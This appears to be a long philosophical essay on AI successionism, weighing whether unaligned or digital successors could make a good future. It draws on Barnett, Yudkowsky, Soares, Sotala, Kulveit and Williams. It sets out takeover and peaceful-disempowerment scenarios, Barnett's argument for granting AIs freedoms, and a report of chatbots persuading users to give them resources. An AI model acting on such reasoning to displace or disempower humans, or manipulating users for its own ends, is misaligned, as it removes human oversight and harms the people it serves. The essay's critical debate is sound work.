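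One critic, who works on AI safety, thinks Barnett is wrong about where most of the value would come from. Minds that do economic work would produce welfare only as a by-product, whereas someone trying to create welfare could produce far more with the same computers. Suppose ordinary computing yields 1 unit of welfare per unit of computing, and computing designed for welfare yields 1,000. If humans spent 1 per cent of their computing on welfare, their future would average about 11 units, against 1 unit for AIs that spent nothing on it. On these numbers, nearly all the value comes from a small altruistic minority, so it hardly matters that most people are not utilitarians.

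Barnett replies that AIs might use the same methods to make themselves happy, and that a utilitarian should count selfish happiness as much as any other. The critic doubts that current training would give AIs preferences about their own experiences, and expects them to care about outcomes in the world instead. Selfish AIs might also see no reason to create many other minds. The result depends almost entirely on how future AIs would use their resources, and neither side has evidence about that.

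Another critic imagines a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds 1,000, including utilitarianism, with equal weight. AIs aligned with humanity would give utilitarianism a weight of 1 in 1,000. If unaligned AIs drew their values at random from the million, its expected weight would be 1 in a million. On this model, anyone who already holds some of humanity's values should prefer the present mix to a random new one.

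The size of that gap depends on assuming that the draw is random. If unaligned AIs also held 1,000 sets of values and had an even chance of including utilitarianism, its expected weight would be 1 in 2,000, half of what aligned AIs would give it. Barnett thinks utilitarianism is a fairly simple idea that many kinds of conscious mind might reach. The critic thinks humans arrive at it partly because they have empathy and feel pleasure and pain, all of which AIs may lack. Animals have to learn and act with the same brain, and pain might exist to help them do both at once. AI developers can separate learning from acting, so an AI might never need anything like pain. The critic puts the chance that something like this is right at about 20 per cent, and admits that the number is made up.

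Barnett also points out that human values change from one generation to the next. Utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago, so someone who fears that successors will have different values should worry about grandchildren as well as AIs. The critic accepts some of this worry but expects future humans to have much more in common with people today than AIs would, because future humans would share so much of their background with people today.

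Part of the disagreement is about what "unaligned" means. Barnett uses it for an AI that has gone through ordinary commercial training to be helpful and agreeable but does not fully share its makers' preferences, much as an employee does not fully share an employer's. The critic had something more alien in mind. He says that if companies would end up with the kind of AI Barnett describes, he might agree with much of the argument, but he would call that outcome fairly successful alignment. Barnett's case is therefore most convincing for AIs that have absorbed a good deal from people, and much less so for an AI whose goals bear no relation to anything in its training.

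Another commenter objects that the successors might suffer, since AIs would probably spend most of their time producing things, and fear and stress might be useful for motivating them. If so, a large working population would mean a large amount of misery. Barnett's argument that AIs would be conscious does not answer this objection, because it makes suffering more likely as well as happiness.

### Would human extinction then be acceptable?

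One critic says Barnett sometimes seems to suggest that human extinction might be fine because it could lead to more utility, and compares that idea to Nazi thinking. Barnett denies holding this view. He says the death of eight billion people would be a devastating tragedy, but the universe would not lose all its future value if an AI civilisation followed. He thinks an asteroid that left nothing behind would be far worse.

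Whether sentient successors would outlive humanity affects how much delay to AI is justified. If human extinction prevented trillions of future lives, almost any delay would be worthwhile for even a tiny reduction in the risk. If successors would live those lives instead, the case for delay depends mainly on the people alive now, who have a lot to lose from extinction but also a lot to gain from AI that cures diseases and slows ageing.

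Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones to show how large a risk people might accept. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the growth that AI could bring might justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off at high incomes, even infinite wealth adds little, and only small risks are worth taking unless AI also lengthens lives, because extra years can be compared directly with the years people would lose. If people have 40 years left on average and AI has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone immediately, it would have to raise their average remaining lifespan to more than 60 years if they survive for them to gain on average.

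Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay to major medical discoveries could contribute to around a billion premature deaths. That seems too high, because roughly 600 million people die in a decade, and even very good medicine would not have saved all of them. But the number of deaths could still be enormous.

A total utilitarian who agrees with Barnett about successors might still want a delay. One commenter argues that if AIs are going to inherit the future, people should first find out how to make them cooperative and kind. Another says that keeping humans in charge for now preserves option value, because people could still let AIs spread through the universe later if that turned out to be good. Barnett answers that a pause would lead to deaths and require intrusive controls, and that nobody can guarantee people would use the time well. He also thinks that people who appeal to option value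 are assuming that human values are the right ones to choose by. That is a fair point about the limits of human judgement, but a mistaken handover might be permanent, unlike a mistaken delay.

### Why Barnett wants AIs to be free

In a second essay, Barnett argues that people should be willing to let AIs shape the future even if those AIs do not serve human interests. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans gradually lose most of their relative wealth, status and authority but keep their property and legal rights. He makes his comparison with the aristocracy as part of this argument.

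Barnett bases the moral claim on a comparison with children, whom we let grow up, gain the freedoms of an adult and perhaps become powerful. If an AI has the kind of mind that entitles a person to those freedoms, he sees no reason to deny them to it just because it runs on silicon. He accepts that we have much more experience with children than with AIs, and that we should therefore extend freedoms to AIs gradually and restrict any that turn out to be dangerous.

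Barnett then asks us to imagine parents who "align" a genetically engineered child. They want someone who exists only to serve them, with no rights beyond protection from abuse. If the child develops a harmless interest of its own, such as collecting paperclips, they treat this as a defect and replace the child or rewrite its mind. Most people would be horrified, but he says AI researchers talk about AIs in much the same way.

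The example is a strong argument against overriding the wishes of an existing mind. Its implications for choosing which mind to create are less clear, because an AI has no preferences before training, and any training will give it some. Its makers could try to produce an AI that enjoys helping people. Some philosophers consider it disrespectful to create a willing servant, but others may see no victim if the servant is really content.

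The comparison with children also falls short of justifying a transfer of control. A child who grows up gets one vote, but an AI that could copy itself a million times overnight might get a million, enough to outvote every human in a small country. Equal treatment would therefore need some rule for counting minds, and Barnett's principle about substrate does not provide one.

Barnett also makes the practical argument that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to rebel, because they could pursue their goals by working, trading and owning property. If people treated them as tools, violence might be their only way to get what they wanted. One commenter asks how these AIs would get any money, since humans start with nearly all the wealth and AIs are so cheap to copy that competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them.

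Barnett replies that freed slaves also started with little and worked for wages. He suggests that an AI in today's market might earn $20 a month, enough to pay for its hosting and perhaps something more. He sees nothing wrong with subsistence wages for AIs. But if the commenter is right about wages, a free AI would have almost nothing left to spend on its goals, and so little incentive to keep the peace.

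### Successors for a dying humanity

Shiller would choose to replace humanity, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, regard extinction as a loss to prevent and propose successors only as a fallback. They have in mind a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They argue that if conscious life on Earth is the only thing of value in the universe, people who can see that humanity is ending should try to save at least some of that value.

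Lavazza and Vilaça think conscious successors would be best, but they doubt that anyone will soon be able to build them. They consider it more realistic to build a population of humanoid robots that copy the memories, character and behaviour of particular people. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a seriously ill girl so that it can take her place if she dies. The robots would probably feel nothing, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of what humans value, because they could extend human knowledge and treat one another well. The robots might also restart biological life from simple chemicals, which could eventually produce sentient beings again.

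Someone would have to decide which traits the robots inherit and which people they copy. Because nations and religions would disagree, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, which people could first vote to adopt. They accept that such systems can inherit bias from their data and designers. But the problem is deeper than they allow, because someone must decide what counts as flourishing before the algorithm can look for traits that help a society flourish. People would probably have the same disagreement over how to train it.

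Lavazza and Vilaça also consider the case in which an AI itself destroys humanity. Since humans had created and educated it, they say, it would be a kind of "super-successor" that carried on much of what people had been and done, though perhaps not the successor we would have wanted. Erler finds this unlikely. In the usual scenario, a powerful AI, probably without consciousness, pursues a goal people gave it in a way they never intended, such as giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Its makers would have designed it as an effective tool, so he sees little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

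Barnett would probably answer that consciousness can arise without anyone aiming for it. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and some of them became conscious anyway, so an AI that started as a tool might be conscious too. But Erler's point is broader, since a successor would also need good relationships, some concern for others and goals that let its life go well. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a tool acquired all of these by accident.

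Erler also doubts that a world of unconscious robot successors would have much value. He suspects that few people would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, with nobody ever aware of any of it, even if they wrote great novels or mastered the piano. A preference utilitarian might disagree, but anyone who thinks that welfare requires experience should agree with him.

In one respect, the fallback is easier to justify than the other proposals. The alternative is an empty planet, so a future with even slight value would be an improvement. But the fallback could not insure people against a hostile AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of finished successors might defeat one, and Erler replies that a network strong enough to do so could presumably have saved humanity.

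### How AIs that share human values could displace humans

AIs might displace people even if they cared about exactly the same things as people do, because they might be able to turn resources into welfare much more efficiently. A digital mind needs no food and very little space, and it might experience more happiness in a day than a person does. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries".

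Suppose that a good human life takes 1,000 units of resources and an equally good digital life takes 1. Someone who wanted as much welfare as possible would then use the resources for one human life to support 1,000 digital lives instead, even if they cared about humans. Shiller extends this reasoning beyond humanity in a footnote, saying that it would be about as plausible to replace all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much.

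Ordinary moral views could partly support the same conclusion. Most societies would help a group of people who needed expensive support to live well, up to a point, but if that support cost a trillion dollars, they might decide to let the group die out humanely. Digital minds with human values could come to see biological humans the same way, especially if biological humans needed far more resources to live well than digital minds did.

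Humans could lose control by consent. People might create digital minds that want freedom, such as companions, copies of dead relatives or uploads of themselves. If the public came to see these minds as moral patients, it might give them the right to earn wages, own property and vote. In one survey, experts predicted that within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would favour protecting them from harm and about a third would favour wider civil rights. Digital minds that could copy themselves might then gain enough votes to win elections legally.

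The digital minds might still decide to keep humans, out of gratitude to their creators or respect for existing property rights. As with the superintelligence in the LessWrong post, this would use very little of their resources, perhaps less than 0.00001 per cent.

But a small percentage is reassuring only if the AIs don't try to maximise welfare. If all their resources could support 10^20 digital lives, then 0.00001 per cent of those resources could support 10 trillion, about a thousand times as many as the humans now alive. A strict total utilitarian would regard keeping the humans as an enormous sacrifice. AIs with a more ordinary mixture of values, including loyalty and respect for promises, would be much more likely to make that sacrifice. Humans could therefore be safer with successors less devoted to maximising welfare, even though welfare is the measure of a good future in the successor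 argument.

It might help if humans governed Earth while digital minds governed the rest of the reachable universe and had no vote in human affairs. This would be like the peace between a powerful country and a weak neighbour, in which the powerful country usually respects the border even though it could cross it. That peace would come under strain if the weak neighbour spent trillions of dollars on each of its residents when the money could have saved millions of lives elsewhere, because many decent people would feel they ought to intervene.

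## What a future full of sentient minds could still lack

Yudkowsky thinks a good future needs sentience but also several other things, and that minds nobody shaped with care would probably lack at least one of them. So even if humanity's successors are sentient and not miserable, the future may not be good.

He made the argument in January 2009. According to a forum summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, someone could get everything else right when building an AI, leave out one thing humans value, and end up with a future that is dull, flat, pointless or empty.

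Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but has no objection to repetition. It might work out which experience is best and then replay it until the end of time, perhaps with slightly different pixel colours. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of making a discovery, finding a perfect lover or helping a friend, but does not care whether any of this really happens, so it could produce the feelings alone. Finally, he imagines an optimiser that has no experiences and makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. He is not sure this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

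The last of these futures lacks sentience, but the other two are full of happy experience, and a total utilitarian who cares only about feelings could deny that anything has gone wrong in them. Yudkowsky has no proof that the utilitarian is mistaken. He relies on readers finding that they would not want such a future, as many probably will.

A common objection is that boredom is useful, so any capable mind would have it. According to one critic, spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem untroubled by monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. The animals that suffer tend to live long lives in changing surroundings where they have to keep learning. The critic concludes that incurious AIs will lose if AIs have to compete with one another, so people should keep the competition going instead of trying to write human values into a machine.

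Yudkowsky answers that usefulness justifies exploring only as long as an agent expects to gain from it. An agent choosing a restaurant for each of the next 1,000 evenings might try 50 and then eat at the best one for the other 950. A human would get bored of it, but an efficient optimiser would not. Competition could also push an AI to keep finding new methods without changing its goals. An AI that mines gold has to look for new deposits and better drills, but it doesn't have to get bored of gold.

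Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose life stories he could never follow. But he thinks such a civilisation will come about only if something powerful wants it. The wish for a strange and wonderful universe is itself a value, which some humans hold and a paperclip maximiser does not. Barnett, by contrast, expects AIs to absorb many human values from their training.

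### When one missing part ruins the whole

Yudkowsky compares human values to a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach somebody who is 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. The comparison assumes that a future missing one part of what humans value could lose most of its value, rather than a proportionate share.

Suppose a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of sentience, happiness, variety, contact with reality and freedom. If value is additive, the future's overall value is the average of these scores, so a future that completely lacks one of them can still score up to 0.8. If value is multiplicative, the overall value is their product, so a 0 on any one of them makes the overall value 0, however high the other scores are.

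| Future | Sentience | Happiness | Variety | Reality | Freedom | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| One happy moment repeated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0% |
| Almost no variety | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 82% | 10% |
| Slightly flawed throughout | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 33% |
| Free, varied explorers who feel nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0% |

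Anyone who thinks sentience is necessary has to reject the purely additive view, which gives 60 per cent to the explorers who feel nothing, but doesn't have to accept the purely multiplicative one. They could instead multiply the sentience score by the average of the other four scores, which would give the explorers 0 and the repeated moment 75 per cent. So sentience could be necessary but not sufficient even if value isn't fragile. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires variety, or something else besides sentience, to be a multiplier too. He claims only that some losses are total, so his view is a mixture of this kind, with more than one multiplier.

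*No Easy Eutopia* also treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, which summarises its argument, gives population ethics as one of those factors. A total utilitarian might want to fill the universe with huge numbers of lives barely worth living. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, so each of those lives could make the world worse. A society that chose the wrong theory could lose almost all the value it could have achieved, and there may be no option that most reasonable theories would accept.

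In the multiplicative model, a future keeps less of the possible value as the number of factors grows. With 20 factors, each at 0.8, it keeps about 1 per cent. With a little over 200, it keeps about 10^-20. The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that, on such numbers, making the future better would matter astronomically more than making sure there is one. Some readers will accept that conclusion, and others will take it as a reason to doubt that value is multiplicative.

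The critic also objects that factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative scores would not help, because two negatives multiply to a positive. A future that scored −1 for happiness, −1 for freedom and 1 for everything else would get a perfect score of 1. Counting suffering separately and subtracting it makes more sense.

Even if very few possible futures are good, a good one need not be unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. This is reassuring only if whoever controls the future is trying to make it good, so it doesn't help with Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which has a different goal.

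How much harm a small error does also depends on how hard an AI pursues its goals. An AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty might behave almost exactly like one with the right ideas in an ordinary office, and the difference might become serious only when it was rearranging galaxies. An AI might also achieve 99 per cent of its goals with few resources and have little reason to seek more. The fragility argument is much more worrying for an AI whose goals always favour gaining more resources, and it is unclear whether advanced AIs would have such goals.

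The argument is also a problem for people who want humans in control. No two people have exactly the same values, so if a small difference were enough to ruin the future, each person should dread anyone else's ideal world nearly as much as an AI's. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of human control has to show that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, or would share power and compromise.

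### How Soares ranks the possible futures

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a scale for futures in a 2022 essay. His colleague Rob Bensinger put the essay together and devised many of its categories. The categories concern the cosmic endowment, excluding anything inside the defended borders of an advanced alien civilisation.

| Outcome | How good it is |
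|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 per cent of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
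| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Conscious Meh is where Yudkowsky would presumably put the endlessly repeated moment.

Soares applies the scale to four scenarios and expects a big drop in value from each one to the next. In the first, people work out how to align superintelligence and use it to pursue what they would ideally want. In the second, they somehow never build superintelligence, which he thinks so unlikely that he imagines someone simulating the world and stopping them. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over. In the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

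The second scenario scores badly partly because he expects unaided humans to meet somebody stronger. He gives a 50 per cent chance that aliens eventually take over, a 30 per cent chance that an AI built by aliens does, and a 20 per cent chance that humans keep control. Soares calls his numbers very rough, unstable and off the cuff, and says they come from no quantitative model. He gives them as odds, which convert to these percentages:

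| Outcome | Humans never build superintelligence | The same, if humans also keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 3% | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | 42% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | 3% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About 0% | About 0% |

In the first column, the two utopias have a combined chance of 18 per cent, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the 20 per cent of cases in which humans keep control. Soares therefore expects alien rule to produce a utopia very rarely, though he thinks it would often be tolerable or better.

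Soares ranks misaligned AI below a random alien species because he expects it to be emptier, not because he dislikes strange minds. He wants people to build sentient minds in silicon and befriend them, and he hopes his descendants will have values that would make him boggle. He would be glad to meet aliens even if that left humans with a smaller part of the universe.

Soares thinks evolved aliens are more likely than AIs to care about something we would recognise, such as their young, partly because of how their values arise. Evolution selects aliens, like humans, for leaving descendants, and many of them will have had to get along in societies. AI developers select for performance on tasks that seem to need intelligence, and he expects the resulting goals to have much less in common with ours.

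The other reason is sentience. Soares suspects that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history, and that a mind can be extremely capable without it. He imagines a time machine that performs a random sequence of actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips and, if not, resets time and tries another sequence. The machine would fill the universe with paperclips and build strong defences around its factories without ever having a thought. Nobody could build it, but it shows that something could in principle steer the future without feeling anything.

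He gives odds of 2 or 3 to 1 against sentience being common among advanced alien species, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that his reasoning about this contains a huge mistake. He is more pessimistic about AI, and is about 90 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of hundreds of unrelated, randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious.

Soares does not think a lack of sentience settles whether a future has value. He guesses that the most common aliens are "unconscious brethren", creatures with a rich history and a weird culture but no feelings. He finds it plausible that humanity, on reflection, would strongly prefer a universe of such creatures to an empty one. Yudkowsky wrote that a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist, so the two disagree about whether sentience is necessary for a future to have value. Some of the appeal of Soares's examples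 comes from humans who meet the aliens and enjoy their company. Without humans, it is harder to say who would benefit from the weird culture.

Soares ranks aliens above AI because he expects their values to overlap more with human values. This main step in the comparison is open to challenge, since he has only one example of a technological species and admits that it is hard to generalise from it. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing might have more in common with people than an egg-laying hive species does. Soares could answer that predicting what humans write is different from wanting what humans want. Experience with trained AIs provides some evidence on whether they share human values, but there is no comparable evidence about aliens.

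If aliens are better because they evolved, people could try to evolve their successors. Christiano once described a deliberately implausible plan of this kind. Someone simulates the Earth, restarts the simulation until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then shows its members the real world and gives them control of it. Since the simulation could run about a thousand times faster than real life, they would soon overtake us. Christiano suggests first testing whether they are nice, meaning willing to do the same for another civilisation instead of risking extinction. One commenter doubts that anyone could predict an alien society's behaviour well enough, and thinks this might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

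Another commenter objects that anyone willing to give the simulated people control must already expect them to want roughly what we want. If so, the plan is an indirect way of getting human values into a successor. Soares doubts cruder versions, in which developers keep AIs in a closed environment and reward the ones that multiply, because brains and AI systems have very different designs and he thinks the developers would get many details of the environment wrong.

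### What diversity could mean

"Diversity" can refer to the number of minds, kinds of mind, ways of life or values. Two imagined worlds show how a future can have many of one and few of another.

A world called the Choir has ten billion minds of a thousand kinds, some biological, some digital and some crystalline. They all spend every day singing the same song, but for a thousand different reasons: some to honour the dead, some for pleasure, some to prove a point about harmony. Another world, the Harbour, has one billion ordinary humans. They live in a thousand different ways, as sailors, cooks, hermits, gamblers and so on, but they all ultimately want only to please the same god.

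| | Choir | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Minds | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Kinds of mind | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ways of life | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ultimate values | 1,000 | 1 |

The Choir is ahead on three of the four counts, but most visitors would probably find the Harbour more varied. The number of minds hardly seems to be a form of diversity, since copying one singer a billion times would increase it by a billion. Someone who hopes that AI will fill the galaxy with diverse sentient life should therefore say which of the other three they mean.

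Whether diversity is good in itself is a separate question. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a future in which many people live different fulfilling lives with one in which the same number all live the same excellent life. In the second future, a designer has worked out which life scores highest and copied it. According to Cosmos Institute, most people would strongly prefer the varied future, but many consequentialists would consider the uniform one at least as good, an implication that now troubles MacAskill.

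Suppose two populations each have 1,000 people. In the first, everyone lives a copy of the same life, which has a wellbeing score of 100. In the second, the lives vary and their scores average 95. Total wellbeing is 100,000 in the first and 95,000 in the second, so anyone who prefers the second for its variety is giving up 5,000 units of wellbeing.

People might have good reasons to prefer the varied future even if they don't value variety for itself. If the designer were wrong about which life is best, all 1,000 people would suffer from the same mistake, but the example stipulates that the scores are correct. People also need others who can surprise and teach them, but the scores should already include the pleasures of company. Nor would anyone be bored, because each copy lives its life only once and has no memory of the others. Anyone who still prefers the varied future seems to value variety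 for its own sake.

One way to explain this is that each further copy of a life adds less value. If each adds half as much as the one before, no number of copies can be worth more than two lives. But the same rule looks terrible when applied to pain, because the tenth of ten identical agonies would count for about a five-hundredth of the first. Almost nobody thinks that torturing a copy is nearly harmless because someone has already tortured the original. A defender of variety could discount only repeated joys, but would have to explain why agonies are different. It may be easier to value variety as a feature of the world as a whole, without treating any individual life as worth less.

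Variety also seems to be valuable only among things that are already worth having. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but a universe filled with them would be no better for that variety. Inventing a new kind of torment would make the world more varied but worse.

The same goes for variety of values. Soares imagines ant-like aliens who are about to wipe out a gentler, less advanced species, the Fuzzies. He thinks a good cosmopolitan, someone who welcomes unfamiliar minds and ways of life, would care about both species but would still protect the Fuzzies, through trade if possible. Someone who gave equal weight to every possible set of values could not object to the slaughter, or to a universe turned into paperclips. Soares also thinks that if humanity could reach three times as much of the universe as the ant-like aliens, it should probably not give up a third of its stars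 to make the shares equal, because humans would probably do more good with them.

### When sentience makes a future worse than an empty one

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written about the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, argued that an unaligned AI might cause such suffering. He was commenting on a post in which Christiano asked which AIs would make good successors. Sotala cares about more than reducing suffering, but he says he would be content with an unaligned AI as long as it did not create lots more suffering. He is unsure how likely it is to do so.

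He starts from the fact that pain appears in a wide range of animals. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that people should treat at least all vertebrates as capable of feeling it. Pain helps guide behaviour, and since evolution produced it, it may be the simplest way to do this. A superintelligence would probably need workers, either robots or programs without bodies, and it might build them to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them do what it wanted.

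Humans with no rivals might still be held back by sympathy, which they evolved because they had to live with one another. A superintelligence with no rivals would have no such need. Even without being cruel, it might make vast numbers of minds that sometimes suffer if it had some use for them and no reason to avoid making them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) likewise warns that a rogue AI might colonise the galaxy without caring about the suffering of less powerful creatures.

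The argument is weakest where it moves from evolution to engineering. Evolution can only modify what already exists, so the fact that it produced pain shows that pain is easy to reach, and a superintelligence might find something better. AIs might also be able to do without pain because their makers can separate learning from acting. Sotala himself says that much depends on what suffering requires. An indifferent AI would probably create many suffering programs if very simple ones can suffer, but it might create few or none if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model.

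Christiano doubts that an AI with indifferent goals would produce much good experience by accident, because it wouldn't be trying to. Suffering might arise without being intended if it helps to get work done, which makes accidental misery somewhat more plausible than accidental bliss. But accidental misery would still fall far short of what an AI could cause deliberately, which is why Soares gives Strong Dystopia a chance of about zero in all four scenarios. Weak Dystopia covers everything between Strong Dystopia and an empty universe, and it could still include more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

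How much suffering it takes to make a populated universe worse than an empty one depends on the theory of value. If a happy life scores 1 and a miserable one scores −10, the total turns negative once more than one mind in eleven is miserable. If a miserable life scores −100 instead, the threshold is one in 101. Many people with person-affecting views see no gain in creating happy minds but think it wrong to create miserable ones. For them, if all the minds were new, a single miserable one would make the universe worse than an empty one, however many happy ones there were.

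If Soares is right that misaligned AIs would almost never be conscious, and the same is true of the workers they build, their future would be a wasteland, but nobody in it would be in pain. The danger of suffering is much greater if Barnett is right that misaligned AIs probably would be conscious.

Keeping humans in charge would not remove the danger. Sotala lists an AI that cares only about humans as another route to large-scale suffering, because it could be as indifferent as an unaligned AI to the programs that work for it. It could do exactly what people asked and give them long, comfortable lives while running trillions of suffering minds that nobody had thought to ask about.

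## Whether humans may favour humanity

Few people would defend loyalty to humanity if it meant an AI running trillions of suffering programs to keep people comfortable. Many who would reject that still think it is acceptable to prefer a human future to an equally happy one without humans, a preference that critics call a prejudice.

People who defend favouring humanity often mix up three claims. The first is that we may care more about humans than about other minds whose lives are just as good. The second is that living people have a right not to be killed, or ruled without their consent. The third is that humanity's continuation matters in itself. The table shows which futures each claim counts against.

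| Future | We may care more about humans | Living people have rights | Humanity's continuation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone and then flourish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs take charge without consent and keep people comfortable | Only if people end up worse off | Yes | No |
| Everyone freely chooses to have no children, and AIs inherit the Earth | Only if we may also favour people not yet born | No | Yes |
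| Humans keep the Earth and AIs settle other galaxies by agreement | No | No | No |

### Rights that do not depend on species

The claim about rights does not depend on favouring humans. Suppose explorers from Earth find a planet of contented, intelligent octopuses and could replace them with ten times as many contented people. Almost anyone would call that murder, even though the victims would not be human. It would be wrong because the octopuses are already alive and do not want to die. People facing an AI takeover could give the same reason, and an AI with no fondness for humans could understand it. The objection to being ruled is just as general, since Pettit's account of domination does not depend on species.

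A strict total utilitarian would reject the argument, because they think a large enough gain in welfare justifies overriding anyone's rights. The same utilitarian would also replace the octopuses, so the disagreement is about whether welfare gains can override rights.

These rights do not reach very far into the future. If everyone now alive freely chose to have no children, humanity would end without anyone's rights being violated. Shiller tries to make replacement compatible with these rights by letting people keep the right to have children. In practice, this might defeat the plan. If one person in a thousand insisted on having a family, about 8 million people would still have children. Ending humanity would almost certainly require overriding someone's choice to have them.

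Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar point in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He says that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways around this are force and trickery. Persuasion is another, but he distrusts it because chatbots have already persuaded some users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and may not have made any progress in moral philosophy in doing so.

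Kulveit also says that people now alive have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come later, and that doing so would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. These claims about humanity's continuation are harder to defend, because people who never exist cannot be wronged in any ordinary sense, and our ancestors wanted many things that we rightly ignore.

### Williams and the charge of speciesism

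The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*, defining it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he credited the word to Richard Ryder and drew on Henry Sidgwick's idea that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's. Singer was writing about animals, but successionists can make the same charge. Kulveit complains that the charge makes defending humanity look like bigotry against digital minds.

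The British philosopher Bernard Williams replies to the charge in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. On his view, people who favour humans need only claim that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more in an absolute sense.

Critics answer that "she's one of us" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams thinks the two work differently. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they seldom relied on race or sex alone. They made claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded, and those claims proved false when examined. "It's a human being" needs no such support. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

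Singer would judge each individual by traits such as self-awareness and rationality instead of by species. Williams asks why these traits should matter morally if being human does not. He argues that if they matter because we prize them, the same reason applies to being human, which we also prize. If the claim is instead that a world containing them is simply better, it relies again on the point of view of the universe. Williams also criticises the idea, used by some utilitarians to correct for bias, of an imaginary observer who takes in all suffering equally. He argues that anyone who experienced all the suffering on Earth, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet.

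That last argument has an obvious gap, because a utilitarian can count happiness as well as suffering. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu both make this objection, according to Grau's defence of Williams, *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016). Savulescu also objects that the difference between racism and favouring humans is an accident of history, since a racist could appeal to race and offer no further reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that Williams himself said the difference does not prove that favouring humans is free of prejudice. This reply clears Williams of a mistake, but it does not answer the charge of prejudice.

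The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise two more problems. Someone who denies that humans are more important also speaks from a human point of view, so the lack of any other point of view favours neither side. If favouring humans is a kind of group loyalty, we need some way to tell acceptable loyalties from unacceptable ones. The notes also point out that we would send less help to the burning building if we knew that the person inside was in a permanent vegetative state, so individual traits seem to matter.

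Grau defends a more modest position, that being human is one legitimate consideration among others. How much it counts is a separate question, and a non-human could sometimes have equal or higher moral status. On this view, people could favour humanity and still owe a great deal to sentient AIs.

### Wise aliens who want humans gone

Williams thinks we have never had to spell out our loyalty to our species because no other creature can ask us to justify it. With animals, the only question is therefore how we should treat them. He imagines how this would change if intelligent aliens arrived. Some are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live very close to us. Others are pleasant and reasonable, and have learned from long experience that peaceful societies cannot tolerate too much cultural independence. They offer to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

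Humans would split into collaborators and resisters. In the last version of the story, the fair-minded, far-sighted aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are removed. Williams does not say impartial moralists would have to agree, but he does not see how, if they hesitated, they could be sure their hesitation was not one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

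The story is powerful partly because it combines two different wrongs. The aliens' intended victims could resist on the ground that nobody may kill the innocent to improve the universe. That principle is as impartial as any utilitarian one, and it would protect the octopuses too. Williams is right that an impartial moralist who only adds up welfare might have to collaborate, but not every impartial moralist only adds up welfare.

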